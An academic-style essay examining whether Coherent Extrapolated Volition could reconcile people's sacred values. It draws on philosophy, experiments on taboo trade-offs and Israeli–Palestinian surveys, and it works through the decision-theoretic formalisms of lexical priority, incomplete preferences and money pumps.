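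Adler's main objection is to the second premise. One person may prefer Renaissance painting and another modern painting, and each may explain the preference by aesthetic values they have held since childhood. Each can fully understand the other's explanation, and they still differ. To rule out such cases, Smith must require a justification that doesn't refer to the person who gives it.

Rationality doesn't clearly require people to give up their sacred values. In a tradition that goes back to Hume and that most economists follow, people are rational if their preferences are consistent, even if they want to eat a saucer of mud. Impartiality doesn't require it either. Adler imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher income taxes for the sake of equality. She explains that equality fits her deepest values, which she and her parents have always held.

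The hill case also shows a problem with the fourth step. Amina can say, without mentioning herself, that the living owe it to the dead to leave their graves alone, whoever the dead are. Boris can accept this as a good justification and still rank saving forty lives a year above it. To get from shared reasons to shared rankings, Smith also needs the claim that reason settles how much each consideration counts, which is exactly what Amina, Boris and Dara disagree about.

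Smith could answer that rationality has properties people haven't noticed, much as people talked about water for centuries without knowing it was H₂O. Adler allows that someone may reasonably believe this, and that convergence would follow, but thinks it just as reasonable to deny it. He is less sympathetic to Smith's suggestion that there would be no moral facts without convergence, which would mean that anyone who believes in moral facts must also believe in convergence. People see widespread moral disagreement and still assert moral truths, and Adler proves that at least one aggregation rule can derive moral facts from advisors who disagree.

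He also mentions two narrower routes to convergence. A relativist could restrict moral claims to communities whose members agree after idealisation, but that wouldn't help anyone who had to act for all of humanity. Or a theorist could count only human advisors and look for evidence that their shared biology makes their views converge. Convergence would then be an empirical prediction, which is how Yudkowsky treats it.

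### Why wishes might cohere

Yudkowsky expects some agreement because he thinks extrapolation would weaken the causes of many disputes, though he doesn't argue that reason compels agreement. Some disputes arise because people make different guesses about facts, which more knowledge would correct, or settle for poor solutions, which more thought would improve. Others come from impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were, or from decisions that we wouldn't want our extrapolated volitions to include.

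Yudkowsky's other reason is that goodwill adds up while hatreds cancel. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, so each side's wishes against the other cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other, which he compares to the photons in a laser.

The point about facts is strong, and even sceptics about convergence concede it. Two people may disagree about whether to legalise euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. The point about goodwill is weaker for sacred values. Neither Amina's devotion to the dead nor Boris's concern for the sick involves hatred. If the two became kinder, both feelings might grow, and Amina and Boris would still want different uses for the same hill.

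If a first extrapolation produced no agreement, Yudkowsky would let the designers extrapolate further or try another plausible definition of what people "want". But they may try only a few alternatives, and a "Last Judge" must check that the answer makes sense. These limits are needed because if designers keep trying definitions until people agree, the agreement may reflect the chosen definition more than people's values. A believer whose objection disappeared only on the third attempt could fairly ask why the first two didn't count.

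### Whether more reflection would bring people closer

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are more pessimistic in their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think it unlikely that most people with power, even under reasonably good conditions, would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. They place more hope in bargains between people who still disagree.

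Moorhouse and MacAskill begin by noting that nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ultimate aims can all want them. Once people have plenty of each, and the technology to pursue their exact aims, their differences will become apparent. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might work towards a uniform state of bliss in which a person has hardly any preferences left. Someone who thinks satisfying preferences is what matters would find that a poor life. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but that is little evidence of how close they will be after a hundred miles.

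Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining religious practice until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Religious commitments can evidently change a great deal, but this one changed after coercion. Because CEV also models people as growing up together, its designers would need a way to distinguish changes of mind caused by argument from those caused by pressure.

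The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so far from what people now want that many people would not act on them if they learned them, or would prefer not to learn them. If there are none, nothing leads people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting to the same views. Forethought stresses how many details such people would have to agree on. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, might disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kinds of brain could best produce them.

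This argument requires more agreement than aggregation needs. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, so on their view a small disagreement can lose a great deal of value. The four people on the hill only have to rank four plans in the same order, which they could do while disagreeing about much else. The comparison with walkers also depends on reflection being at least partly random, whereas good arguments might lead people with different starting views to the same conclusion. But people would still have to agree on details such as how to trade one good off against another, which is where Amina and Boris differ.

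### Whether a fully informed self can give advice

All these arguments assume that there is something a person would want after learning everything relevant. David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned this in the mid-1990s, when they criticized theories that define a person's good by what she would want with full information.

Sobel's objection concerns lives that a person can know only by experiencing them, so her informed self must have some experience of each to compare them. But part of what it is like to live as an Amish woman may depend on not knowing what other lives are available, and an informed self who remembers those other lives can't have that experience. She could instead forget each life before sampling the next and recover all the memories at the end, but nothing guarantees that anyone would judge well after such a shock.

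Rosati adds that what people take in depends on their character. A timid person and a bold one can hear the same facts about a dangerous career and find different facts vivid. There may be no single character that would let a person appreciate every fact properly, and someone changed enough to do so might be too unlike the original person to speak for her.

CEV can tolerate approximations, so these objections matter little in cases like the diamond in the box. They matter more for sacred values. If the good of a marriage or a religious life depends partly on not weighing it against alternatives, an advisor who has sampled all the alternatives would have trouble appreciating it.

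Forethought suspects that many people would find their idealised selves undesirably alien, and cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, which consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, but can't explain why it is good. It insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has discovered something precious or gone wrong. If what is valuable for him is just whatever his idealised self would value, he has no independent fact to check its advice against.

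He also worries that the order of learning matters. Two people who eventually read everything may still end up with different values if they read it in a different order. A person's religious life often does depend on accidents like who taught her to pray as a child or which sceptic she met at university. Two equally careful extrapolations of the same believer could then give opposite answers, and her volition would have a lot of what Yudkowsky calls spread.

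### Whether "knew more" is neutral toward faith

Yudkowsky does not design CEV to assume that religion is false. He says that if some scripture really is the source of all goodness, its followers have nothing to fear, because informed people would follow it. His example is the Pnakotic Manuscripts, a fictional text from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. He also expects the procedure to fail harmlessly if it predicts that humans would not want to be predicted by a machine without an immortal soul.

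The procedure can't be neutral about how to find out what is true, because a machine needs some way of determining the truth before it can work out what a believer would want if she knew it. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy, and the extrapolation assumes that he will one day realise this worldview is a myth. Someone who regards revelation as a source of knowledge might say that ignoring it would leave the believer less informed.

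The effect of more knowledge also depends on why someone holds a duty sacred. Suppose one of Amina's neighbours wants the graves left alone because she thinks the dead suffer when anyone disturbs them. If they don't, correcting her is much like telling Fred which box holds the diamond. Another neighbour thinks people owe their ancestors gratitude and should show it by keeping their graves. She could learn anything about the dead without having to change her mind. Many religious believers have reasons of both kinds. They think that God exists and that people ought to obey him, and only the first of these looks like a question of fact.

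Even if a religion were true, more knowledge might change the religious life of its believers. In John's Gospel, Jesus blesses those who have not seen and yet believe. A person who values that kind of trust might not want a machine to prove her religion true. Her doctrine would survive the extrapolation, but she would lose the chance to believe it without proof.

Yudkowsky imagines that Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Fred's volition is then muddled, and muddled opposition counts for less. Fred is muddled because he would later complain, whereas a believer who won't entertain doubts may never complain, so her stubbornness alone doesn't make her volition muddled. Someone who holds a value sacred in Katsafanas's sense doesn't make her commitment depend on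 winning the argument. If she would keep it even after losing, she isn't contradicting herself, and nothing in Yudkowsky's definition would justify discounting her opposition.

### The al-Qaeda programmers

Yudkowsky reports that people occasionally asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He thought they would probably destroy everyone by accident, as most programmers would. But he imagined an exceptional team that could solve the technical problems, still wanted Islam to conquer the world, and was terrified of making a mistake that would ruin its future.

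One of these programmers proposes a thought experiment in which an atheistic American Jew is writing a superintelligence, and asks what advice would keep even him from ruining the future of Islam. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. The advice has to be general enough for him to accept and for the programmers to follow themselves, since they too may be making errors they can't see. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a version of himself that knew more and had grown up farther with humanity. They couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, so they would tell him to include everyone. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would want the extrapolation to go far enough for everyone else to accept Islam. Yudkowsky thinks he should follow the same advice.

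The thought experiment makes a good case that opponents who know they are fallible could accept the same procedure, but it gives no reason to expect them to converge. The programmers accept extrapolation because they expect it to vindicate Islam, and Yudkowsky doesn't share that expectation. When he discusses whether someone should inspect the result before the AI acts, he says he wouldn't want the programmers to discover that everyone would end up an atheist. He would rather they imagined that Islam had won out and weren't tempted to interfere.

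People might therefore abandon the agreement if they could reliably forecast the result of the extrapolation. A devout programmer who learned that informed humanity would abandon God could reasonably conclude that the extrapolation had gone wrong, much as Carlsmith wonders whether his galaxy-sized self has lost its way. An atheist who learned that everyone would convert might suspect the same. The advice appeals most to people who think they might be mistaken about their deepest commitments, and many people who hold something sacred don't think they might be mistaken about it.

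### Exempting a commitment from revision

The definition of CEV seems to offer such people some protection by requiring that our volition be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Yudkowsky explains that the procedure should use only the desires and traits a person would want it to use. For example, it should determine whether Fred wants a certain desire included before it determines what kind of AI Fred's volition favours. This clause lets people exclude desires they are ashamed of, but a believer might also try to use it to protect her faith, by wishing for it to stay fixed while her other opinions are extrapolated.

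Forethought expects people to reflect only within limits. Many might consult a superintelligent advisor but let it reason only from certain starting beliefs, such as religious ones. Politicians already choose advisors who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken.

Whether the exemption would hold depends on whether the believer's present self or her better-informed self makes the wish. If her present wish is final, her faith is protected, but so is any other belief that someone refuses to give up. A man who hates Steve could keep the procedure from taking into account that Steve is innocent. If her better-informed self decides, she may have lost her faith before she is asked whether she wants to keep it. Yudkowsky's wording suggests that the informed self decides, because it refers to what a person *would* want included. He similarly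 proposes that the procedure first determine what definition of wisdom people would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then let those wiser selves choose again.

Carlsmith sees problems with letting a person's present wishes determine how she reflects. Those wishes may conflict with one another, and it isn't obvious why they should overrule her other wishes, such as the wish to remain faithful. He also thinks that letting her idealised self choose the method of reflection is circular, because nearly any process, including brainwashing, can produce someone who approves of it.

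A procedure could extrapolate the believer both with and without the exemption. If both versions ranked K above H, nobody would need to choose between them when deciding about the hill. If they disagreed, the designers would have to choose whose ranking to enter in the profile, and the definition of CEV does not clearly specify which.

### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

Philip Tetlock and his co-authors, in a 2000 article quoted in the blog post *Tetlock the Prophet*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary values. In one of their experiments, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for a boy's expensive liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time,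 even if he saved the boy. They thought better of him for taking his time when he had to choose between the lives of two boys. Evidently, people object to even considering some trade-offs. A machine that spent a subjective century calculating the price of Amina's graves might offend her even if it decided to leave them alone.

In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca wrote about "protected values", their name for values that people say they won't trade off. They used questionnaires to ask people whether large enough benefits would make acts such as destroying natural forests acceptable. People who answered that no benefit would be enough also tended to care less about how much harm an act did and more about whether they took part in it. Their answers mixed several attitudes that philosophers separate, including something like a side constraint and something like a refusal to weigh quantities.

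Baron and Sarah Leshner then tested how firm such answers were, in experiments published in 2000. They asked people who had called a value absolute to think of counterexamples, cases where the benefits would be great enough to justify violating it. Many thought of some and withdrew their claim that no benefit could ever be enough. People were also more willing to accept a trade-off when the harm to the protected value was small or improbable. Of all these experiments, the one with counterexamples comes closest to extrapolation, because the participants changed their minds by thinking.

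CEV would involve far more reflection than a few minutes' thought. Someone who admits that she would disturb one grave to save a city may still oppose disturbing one for any hospital that anyone is likely to build, as in the milder pattern that Griffin called "discontinuity". Further thought might also lead her back to the rule, if she decided that people who look for exceptions start to find them everywhere. The experiments provide little evidence about people who have organised their lives around a sacred value. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, remark that studies such as those by Baron and Spranca and by Tetlock's group relied on American college students who volunteered.

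### Money and apologies in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

Laboratory results had led some psychologists to call such values "pseudosacred", meaning that people give them up when offered enough in return. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this by surveying people with a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

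The researchers first separated "moral absolutists", who rejected a compromise however much it would benefit their people, from participants whose opposition was less absolute. Among the settlers, 46% said that the Jewish people must never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return as sacred, and about 80% of the refugees considered the right of return sacred.

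Each participant then reacted to a hypothetical peace deal, in one of three versions chosen at random. These are the versions from one of the two experiments with settlers:

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Taboo | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states |
| Taboo with an incentive | The same, and the United States pays Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years |
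| Taboo with a symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

In the experiments with settlers and students, the incentive made non-absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would predict, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Absolutists among the refugees reacted the same way. In the other experiment with settlers, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of war or terrorism, rather than money.

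Symbolic concessions reduced absolutists' opposition. They cut the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust by almost half (odds ratio 0.518), the odds that a settler would intensely support violence by three quarters, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at news of a suicide attack by almost half (odds ratio 0.519). Participants did not become more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully, so better expected results don't explain the change.

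These reactions don't fit lexical priority. If Amina puts the graves first and also cares about lives, offering to save more lives should neither change her ranking of K and H nor make H more hateful. An offer that causes extra anger looks more like a violation of Katsafanas's second condition, that a person may not even contemplate the trade. The success of symbolic concessions suggests that people can sometimes weigh one sacred value against another, or that they soften when the other side acknowledges what they are giving up.

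It is much harder to infer what the same settlers and refugees would want after extrapolation. They reacted to the deals while living in a violent conflict, with no chance to learn new facts or argue with the other side. Ginges and colleagues measured their anger, but an extrapolation procedure would also need data on whether they approved of it. A settler who wished he hated nobody might, like Fred, lose the anger under extrapolation. Another might think that anger is the right response to an attempt to buy holy land, and want his extrapolated self to feel it too.

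### Later evidence

Later work has found similar reactions elsewhere. In 2010, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues reported that a small proportion of Iranians regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred, and that offering economic rewards made those people disapprove more of a deal to end it. Atran wrote in Library of Social Science (2018) that his research with Ginges and Douglas Medin had found that material offers could backfire, and listed Indonesians, Indians and Afghans among the people studied. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent review of research on people's willingness to fight, warns that programmes which try to buy off committed extremists could also backfire. However, Atran's group produced much of this evidence, so it is less independent than the number of countries might suggest.

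A 2025 study, *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, gives a more hopeful picture of whole populations. It used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to assess 256 possible peace deals, and found 55 that both groups valued above the status quo. The shared ground included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, and recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people. In 2007, the Palestinian students had treated a deal that recognised a sacred Jewish right to Israel as a taboo trade-off. The two results are compatible because a population can favour a package on the whole while a minority finds part of it intolerable, and that minority's views still matter under a rule that counts everyone.

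The study closest to a test of "knew more" is *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, which examined whether information about a conflict's costs would change people's attitudes to it. It found partial support. Information about losses had more influence than information about gains, and the effect depended on the audience. Non-religious Israelis, for example, could change their attitudes when they learned of a concrete future threat to democracy, one of their main political values. Such information tells people how a policy will harm things they already care about. Someone who refuses to give up land however great the benefit already treats those harms as irrelevant. Only information about the land itself, such as whether God really promised it to her people, could change her mind.

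## Whether one utility function can represent sacred values

Sacred values that survive reflection must still take a form that a procedure can combine with other people's values. In the variant of CEV that Tarleton describes, the extrapolated people negotiate a combined utility function, and the obvious starting point is a utility function for each person.

The numbers K = 3, M = 2, H = 1 and W = 0 represent Amina's ranking of the four plans, and the same method works for any complete ranking of a finite list. No numerical scale can represent Dara's preferences, because she neither ranks K and H against each other nor considers them equal. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a scale would have to do one or the other.

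Numbers that record only an order are also of little use to an agent that is unsure what its acts will lead to. The large hospital might save 100 lives a year or only 20, and builders elsewhere might dig through a grave nobody knew about. To choose sensibly in such cases, the agent needs numbers it can multiply by probabilities.

### The four axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such numbers exist, in a theorem about lotteries. The notation px + (1 − p)z means a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise. The axioms below follow the statement in *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

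| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | x ≽ y or y ≽ x | Of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z | "At least as good as" carries over from one pair to the next |
| Lottery independence | If x ≻ y and 0 < p < 1, then px + (1 − p)z ≻ py + (1 − p)z | Adding the same chance of a third thing to both sides doesn't change which is better |
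| Continuity | If x ≻ y ≻ z, then px + (1 − p)z ≻ y ≻ qx + (1 − q)z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 | Nothing is so bad that a small enough chance of it always spoils an improvement, and nothing is so good that every chance of it is worth taking |

Economists usually call the third axiom "independence", but it differs from the independence condition for aggregation rules. A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Boris meets the axioms if he cares only about the expected number of lives saved. He would then be indifferent between K, which saves 60, and a lottery with a 60% chance of H and a 40% chance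 of W.

Dara's preferences violate completeness, because K ∥ H. Amina's violate continuity if her priority for the graves extends to chances of losing them. Let K⁺ be a version of K that saves 61 lives a year instead of 60, so that she ranks K⁺ ≻ K ≻ H. Continuity requires her to rank a lottery between K⁺ and H above K if the probability of H is low enough. But if she holds that no gain in lives can make up for even a tiny chance of losing the graves, she ranks K above the lottery even when the probability of H is one in a billion.

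### Continuous amounts

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that some lexical rankings cannot be represented on a numerical scale, even without risk. Suppose a plan can preserve any share g of a burial ground, from 0 to 1, and saves either one life or none. Amina ranks plans by the share preserved and uses lives only to break ties. Suppose also that some function u assigns a number to every plan (g, lives) so that the numbers match her ranking.

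1. For each share g, the plan (g, 1) is better than (g, 0), so there is an interval between u(g, 0) and u(g, 1).
2. Every interval of numbers contains a fraction. Pick one fraction for each g.
3. If g′ is a larger share than g, then (g′, 0) is better than (g, 1), so the whole interval for g′ lies above the one for g. The two shares therefore have different fractions.
4. This gives every number between 0 and 1 a fraction of its own. But there are too few fractions for that, because one can list all the fractions in a sequence and Georg Cantor proved that one can't list all the real numbers. So u doesn't exist.

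The proof applies to functions whose values are real numbers. Rizza (2015) shows that a single function can represent such a ranking if its values come from a number system that extends the real numbers.

Debreu's problem does not arise when outcomes are certain, because graves come in whole numbers. If G is the number of graves left undisturbed and L the number of lives saved, the formula G + L/(L + 1) ranks every plan as Amina does, since L/(L + 1) is always less than 1 and no number of lives can outweigh a grave. When outcomes are uncertain, a plan can preserve a grave with any probability between 0 and 1. If Amina puts even the smallest difference in that probability ahead of lives, Debreu's proof applies to her again.

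### Ordered lists of numbers

Treating the loss of a grave as infinitely bad doesn't solve the problem, as the philosopher Martin Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose a doctor must give a dying patient one of three drugs, which carry a 20% chance, a 1% chance and a tiny chance of a fatal reaction. If death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is too, so the theory implies that the three drugs are equally good choices.

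In 1954, Melvin Hausner developed a better method, which gives each outcome an ordered list of numbers. Amina's lists might have a score for the graves followed by the number of lives: (2, 60) for K, (1, 50) for M, (0, 100) for H and (0, 0) for W. She compares the first entries and looks at the second only if the first are equal, much like putting words in alphabetical order. For a lottery, she averages each entry separately. The doctor can use the same method, with expected deaths as the first entry, and must then choose the safest drug.

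This method drops the continuity axiom but keeps the other three. It exactly represents a strict version of Amina's view, including her refusal to accept a one-in-a-billion chance of H in exchange for an extra life.

### Sets of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also doubted that people can always say which of two things they prefer. They suggested that a theory without completeness would need utilities with several dimensions, but did not work out the details. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) developed such a theory in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They proved that if preferences over lotteries meet the remaining axioms, there is a set of utility functions such that x ≽ y if and only if x has at least as high an expected utility as y on every function in the set.

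Two functions are enough for Dara, one for how a plan treats the graves and one for lives:

| Plan | Graves | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 60 |
| M | 1 | 50 |
| H | 0 | 100 |
| W | 0 | 0 |

K scores higher than M on both functions, and M scores higher than W on both, so K ≻ M ≻ W. H ties with W on graves and scores higher on lives, so H ≻ W. K and M both score higher than H on graves but lower on lives, so neither is ranked against H. These are the same numbers as in Amina's lists. The only difference is that Amina looks at lives after graves, while Dara requires both scores to agree.

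The continuity axiom needs different wording for such rankings. Suppose a lottery yields K⁺ except for a tiny chance of a hospital over the graves that saves only 60 lives. However small that chance is, Dara doesn't rank the lottery above K, because it puts the graves at risk, so Dara fails the version in the table of axioms. Dubra and colleagues' theorem instead requires that if x ≽ y holds at every step as the lotteries x and y gradually change, it also holds for the lotteries they approach. Dara meets this condition, but Amina doesn't.

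The scores also commit Dara to opinions about risk that a ranking of the four plans doesn't contain. If moving the graves with full rites (M) scores exactly halfway between leaving them alone and building over them, Dara must prefer a coin toss between K and H to M. The coin toss has the same expected score for graves as M, 1, and saves an average of 80 lives a year instead of 50. If M scored 1.8 for graves, Dara wouldn't rank it against the coin toss. An extrapolation procedure would therefore have to find out what Dara thinks about risking desecration as well as about desecration itself.

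Adding weighted averages of the two functions to the set doesn't change Dara's ranking, because when both functions rank two options the same way, so does every average. Each average sets a rate for trading graves against lives. Dara therefore ranks one option above another only when that ranking holds at every possible rate, including the extremes at which only graves or only lives matter.

A narrower range of rates produces the pattern that Chang calls parity. Suppose someone thinks that leaving the hill alone is worth between 20 and 200 lives a year, but can't be more exact. K then scores between 80 and 260. A large hospital that saved 61 lives would be worse than K at every rate, one that saved 100 would be unranked against K, and one that saved 300 would be better at every rate. Broome's vague comparisons have the same mathematical form, because each of his sharpenings could be one function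 in the set.

Robert Aumann had proposed a different solution in 1962. He looked for a single function that agrees with every comparison a person makes, and he disregarded the pairs they leave unranked. Many functions do this for Dara. One hundred times the graves score plus the number of lives gives 260 for K, 150 for M, 100 for H and 0 for W, which is Amina's order. Simply adding the two scores gives Boris's order. An AI that maximised either function would never choose a plan that Dara ranks below another available plan. But as Dubra and colleagues pointed out in a 2002 draft of their paper, nobody could recover the original preferences from such a function. If Dara's contribution to the collective decision took this form, nobody could tell it apart from Amina's or Boris's.

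A person may have both kinds of sacred value. Dara, for example, might refuse to rank graves against lives but put both before money. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that several ordered lists can together represent preferences that lack both completeness and continuity.

### Tiny chances of desecration

A lexical ranking can be hard to follow in practice. A trench for a clinic's water pipe might cut through a burial that nobody recorded. The strict version of Amina's view requires her to reject the clinic if another site has a slightly lower chance of containing a grave, however many more lives the clinic would save. Lives would count only when two plans posed exactly the same risk to graves, which almost never happens.

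In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Huemer argues that the alternatives are no better. Amina could give the graves priority only when a plan is certain to destroy some, but then her priority would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain. Or she could set a limit and refuse only risks above it. Suppose her limit is 1% and two clinics, on separate sites, each have a 0.9% chance of disturbing a grave. If each would save enough lives, she may build either one, whether or not she builds the other. But building both has about a 1.8% chance of disturbing at least one grave, so she may not build both. Michael Smith, who defended convergence among rational people, had earlier criticised absolute moral prohibitions on similar grounds. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), he and Jackson considered whether one may shoot a skier who is endangering several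 people's lives, when it is unclear whether the skier is doing so on purpose.

A defender of risk limits might say that each limit applies to a whole series of acts, so building the first clinic uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. If an absolute ban on punishing the innocent allows only a limited risk of doing so, a society that holds millions of trials will exceed the limit even if every jury is very careful. If each juror counts only the risks from trials they have sat on, the standard of proof for a defendant will depend on who is on the jury. An AI acting for all of humanity couldn't even spread the risk among many agents. If it made a million independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disturbing a grave, it would have a 63% chance of disturbing at least one.

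The limit could instead apply to the risk each person faces. Huemer tests this with a soldier who can end a just war in more than one way, but may not impose more than a 10% risk of wrongful death on anyone. He may not shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But he may have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk. A limit on the risk to each grave would have similar results.

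Huemer recommends giving up lexical priority. If destroying the graves has a finite weight against a plan, a 1% chance of destroying them has 1% of that weight, and the inconsistencies disappear. Amina would then have to accept that some number of lives outweighs the graves, which she denies.

Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends lexical priority by ignoring very small risks, an approach Martin Smith builds on. One removes every outcome whose probability falls below a threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and then compares the ordered lists as before. This would let people drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a minute chance of killing someone on the way, without implying that enough headaches could outweigh a death.

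However, what counts as a very small risk depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In Smith's example, a friend with a headache needs a painkiller, and one pill in a pile of ten million is poisoned. If the threshold is one in five million, the chance of handing over the poisoned pill is small enough to ignore. But if each pill counts as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold, and ignoring them all leaves nothing to base a choice on. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every version of the approach depends on how one divides the possibilities. Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes instead of merely improbable ones. Picking the poisoned pill would be no more abnormal than picking any other, so the risk would count. This gives Amina a reason to disregard a freak accident, but she would need an account of which accidents are abnormal.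 If unrecorded graves are common in the region, finding one would be normal.

Another solution is to treat the values of G + L/(L + 1) as ordinary utilities, which satisfy all four axioms. This preserves Amina's ranking of plans whose results are certain, but lets her accept small risks. For example, she would replace clinics that save 60 lives with clinics that save 100 if the chance of disturbing one grave was below about 0.65%. But she must count each additional life for less, so that the first life saved counts 5,050 times as much as the hundredth. Smith objects that scales of this kind value different people's well-being differently. Boris would surely agree, but Amina's claim that no number of lives could outweigh a grave already commits her to some limit of this kind on the value of lives if she wants a single scale.

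### Money pumps

A different objection to gaps is that an agent that has them may accept a series of swaps that leaves it worse off than when it started, which economists call a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) uses this argument to defend completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The simplest example, which he credits to Chang, involves only K, H and H⁺, the version of H that saves 101 lives a year. Suppose Dara is in charge of the hill and knows which offers are coming, and H⁺ is the current plan.

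1. Someone offers to replace H⁺ with K. Dara thinks neither is better, so Dara has no objection and accepts.
2. The next offer is to replace K with H. Again, neither is better, and Dara accepts.
3. Dara is left with H, which is worse than H⁺, and could have kept H⁺ by refusing both offers.

Dara can refuse, so the example shows only that gaps permit the loss. Gustafsson therefore constructs a series that forces the loss if she follows a rule of caution, under which she never passes up an option for a later choice that might leave her with something worse and can't leave her with anything better. In a version for the hill, Dara starts with a hospital that stands over the graves and saves 102 lives a year.

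| Offer | If Dara accepts | If Dara declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital saves 101 | Offer 2 follows |
| 2 | The hospital saves 100 | Offer 3 follows |
| 3 | The hill stays untouched and clinics save 60 | Offer 4 follows |
| 4 | The hill stays untouched and clinics save 59 | The hospital saves 102, as at the start |

Dara works backwards. At offer 4, Dara could choose either plan, because Dara doesn't rank them. At offer 3, the rule of caution requires Dara to take the clinics that save 60, since declining could mean saving only 59. At offer 2, Dara might therefore end up with either the hospital that saves 100 or the clinics that save 60, and neither is better than a hospital that saves 101. The rule then requires Dara to accept offer 1, so Dara saves one fewer life a year than was possible.

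*There are no coherence theorems* replies that Dara can avoid both losses by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. In the first example, Dara has turned down H⁺ and so refuses H and keeps K. In the second, Dara has turned down the clinics that save 60 by offer 4, so Dara won't accept clinics that save 59. Knowing this in advance, Dara can safely decline every offer and keep the hospital that saves 102. The post also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as they are transitive and the agent knows the offers in advance and thinks ahead.

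Gustafsson considers such policies and rejects them. He would say that when Dara has to choose between K and H, H⁺ is no longer available, and the lost opportunity shouldn't affect the decision. He finds it hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning the policy at that point. But this shows at most that Dara may abandon it. Since Dara prefers neither K nor H to the other, Dara may also keep to the policy, and then suffers no loss. The post distinguishes between what rationality requires and what an advanced AI will do. The designers of an extrapolation procedure only need the AI to follow the policy reliably.

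The policy has its own drawback, because it lets past choices settle questions that Dara's values leave open. Suppose two towns share Dara's values. One has given up H⁺ for K, so it will refuse H from now on. The other has given up K⁺ for H, so it will refuse K. A comment on the LessWrong post *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* makes a related point, that an agent with this kind of policy settles on a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, even though they remain incomplete.

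Dara's two functions also don't determine which option to choose. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) recommends that AI systems have objectives with gaps, and lists what they might do when they reach one. They could do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal. On the hill, doing nothing would leave the sick without a hospital or clinics, so it wouldn't be neutral between the two duties. Asking Dara would produce the same answer as before. Choosing at random would favour neither duty, but Dara might think it a poor way to treat the dead.

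### The costs compared

Each attitude that people express by calling something sacred has its own way of fitting, or failing to fit, into numbers.

| Attitude | What can represent it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority | Ordered lists, or one capped function if small risks are acceptable | Tiny risks outweigh any number of lives, or later lives count for less |
| Gap in the ranking | A set of functions | Something other than the person's values must decide between unranked options |
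| Parity | A set of functions with a limited range of exchange rates | The same, though in fewer cases |
| Side constraint | A function or list that records whose act it was | Each person needs different numbers for the same events |
| Refusal to compare | None captures the refusal itself | The numbers come from comparisons the person rejects |

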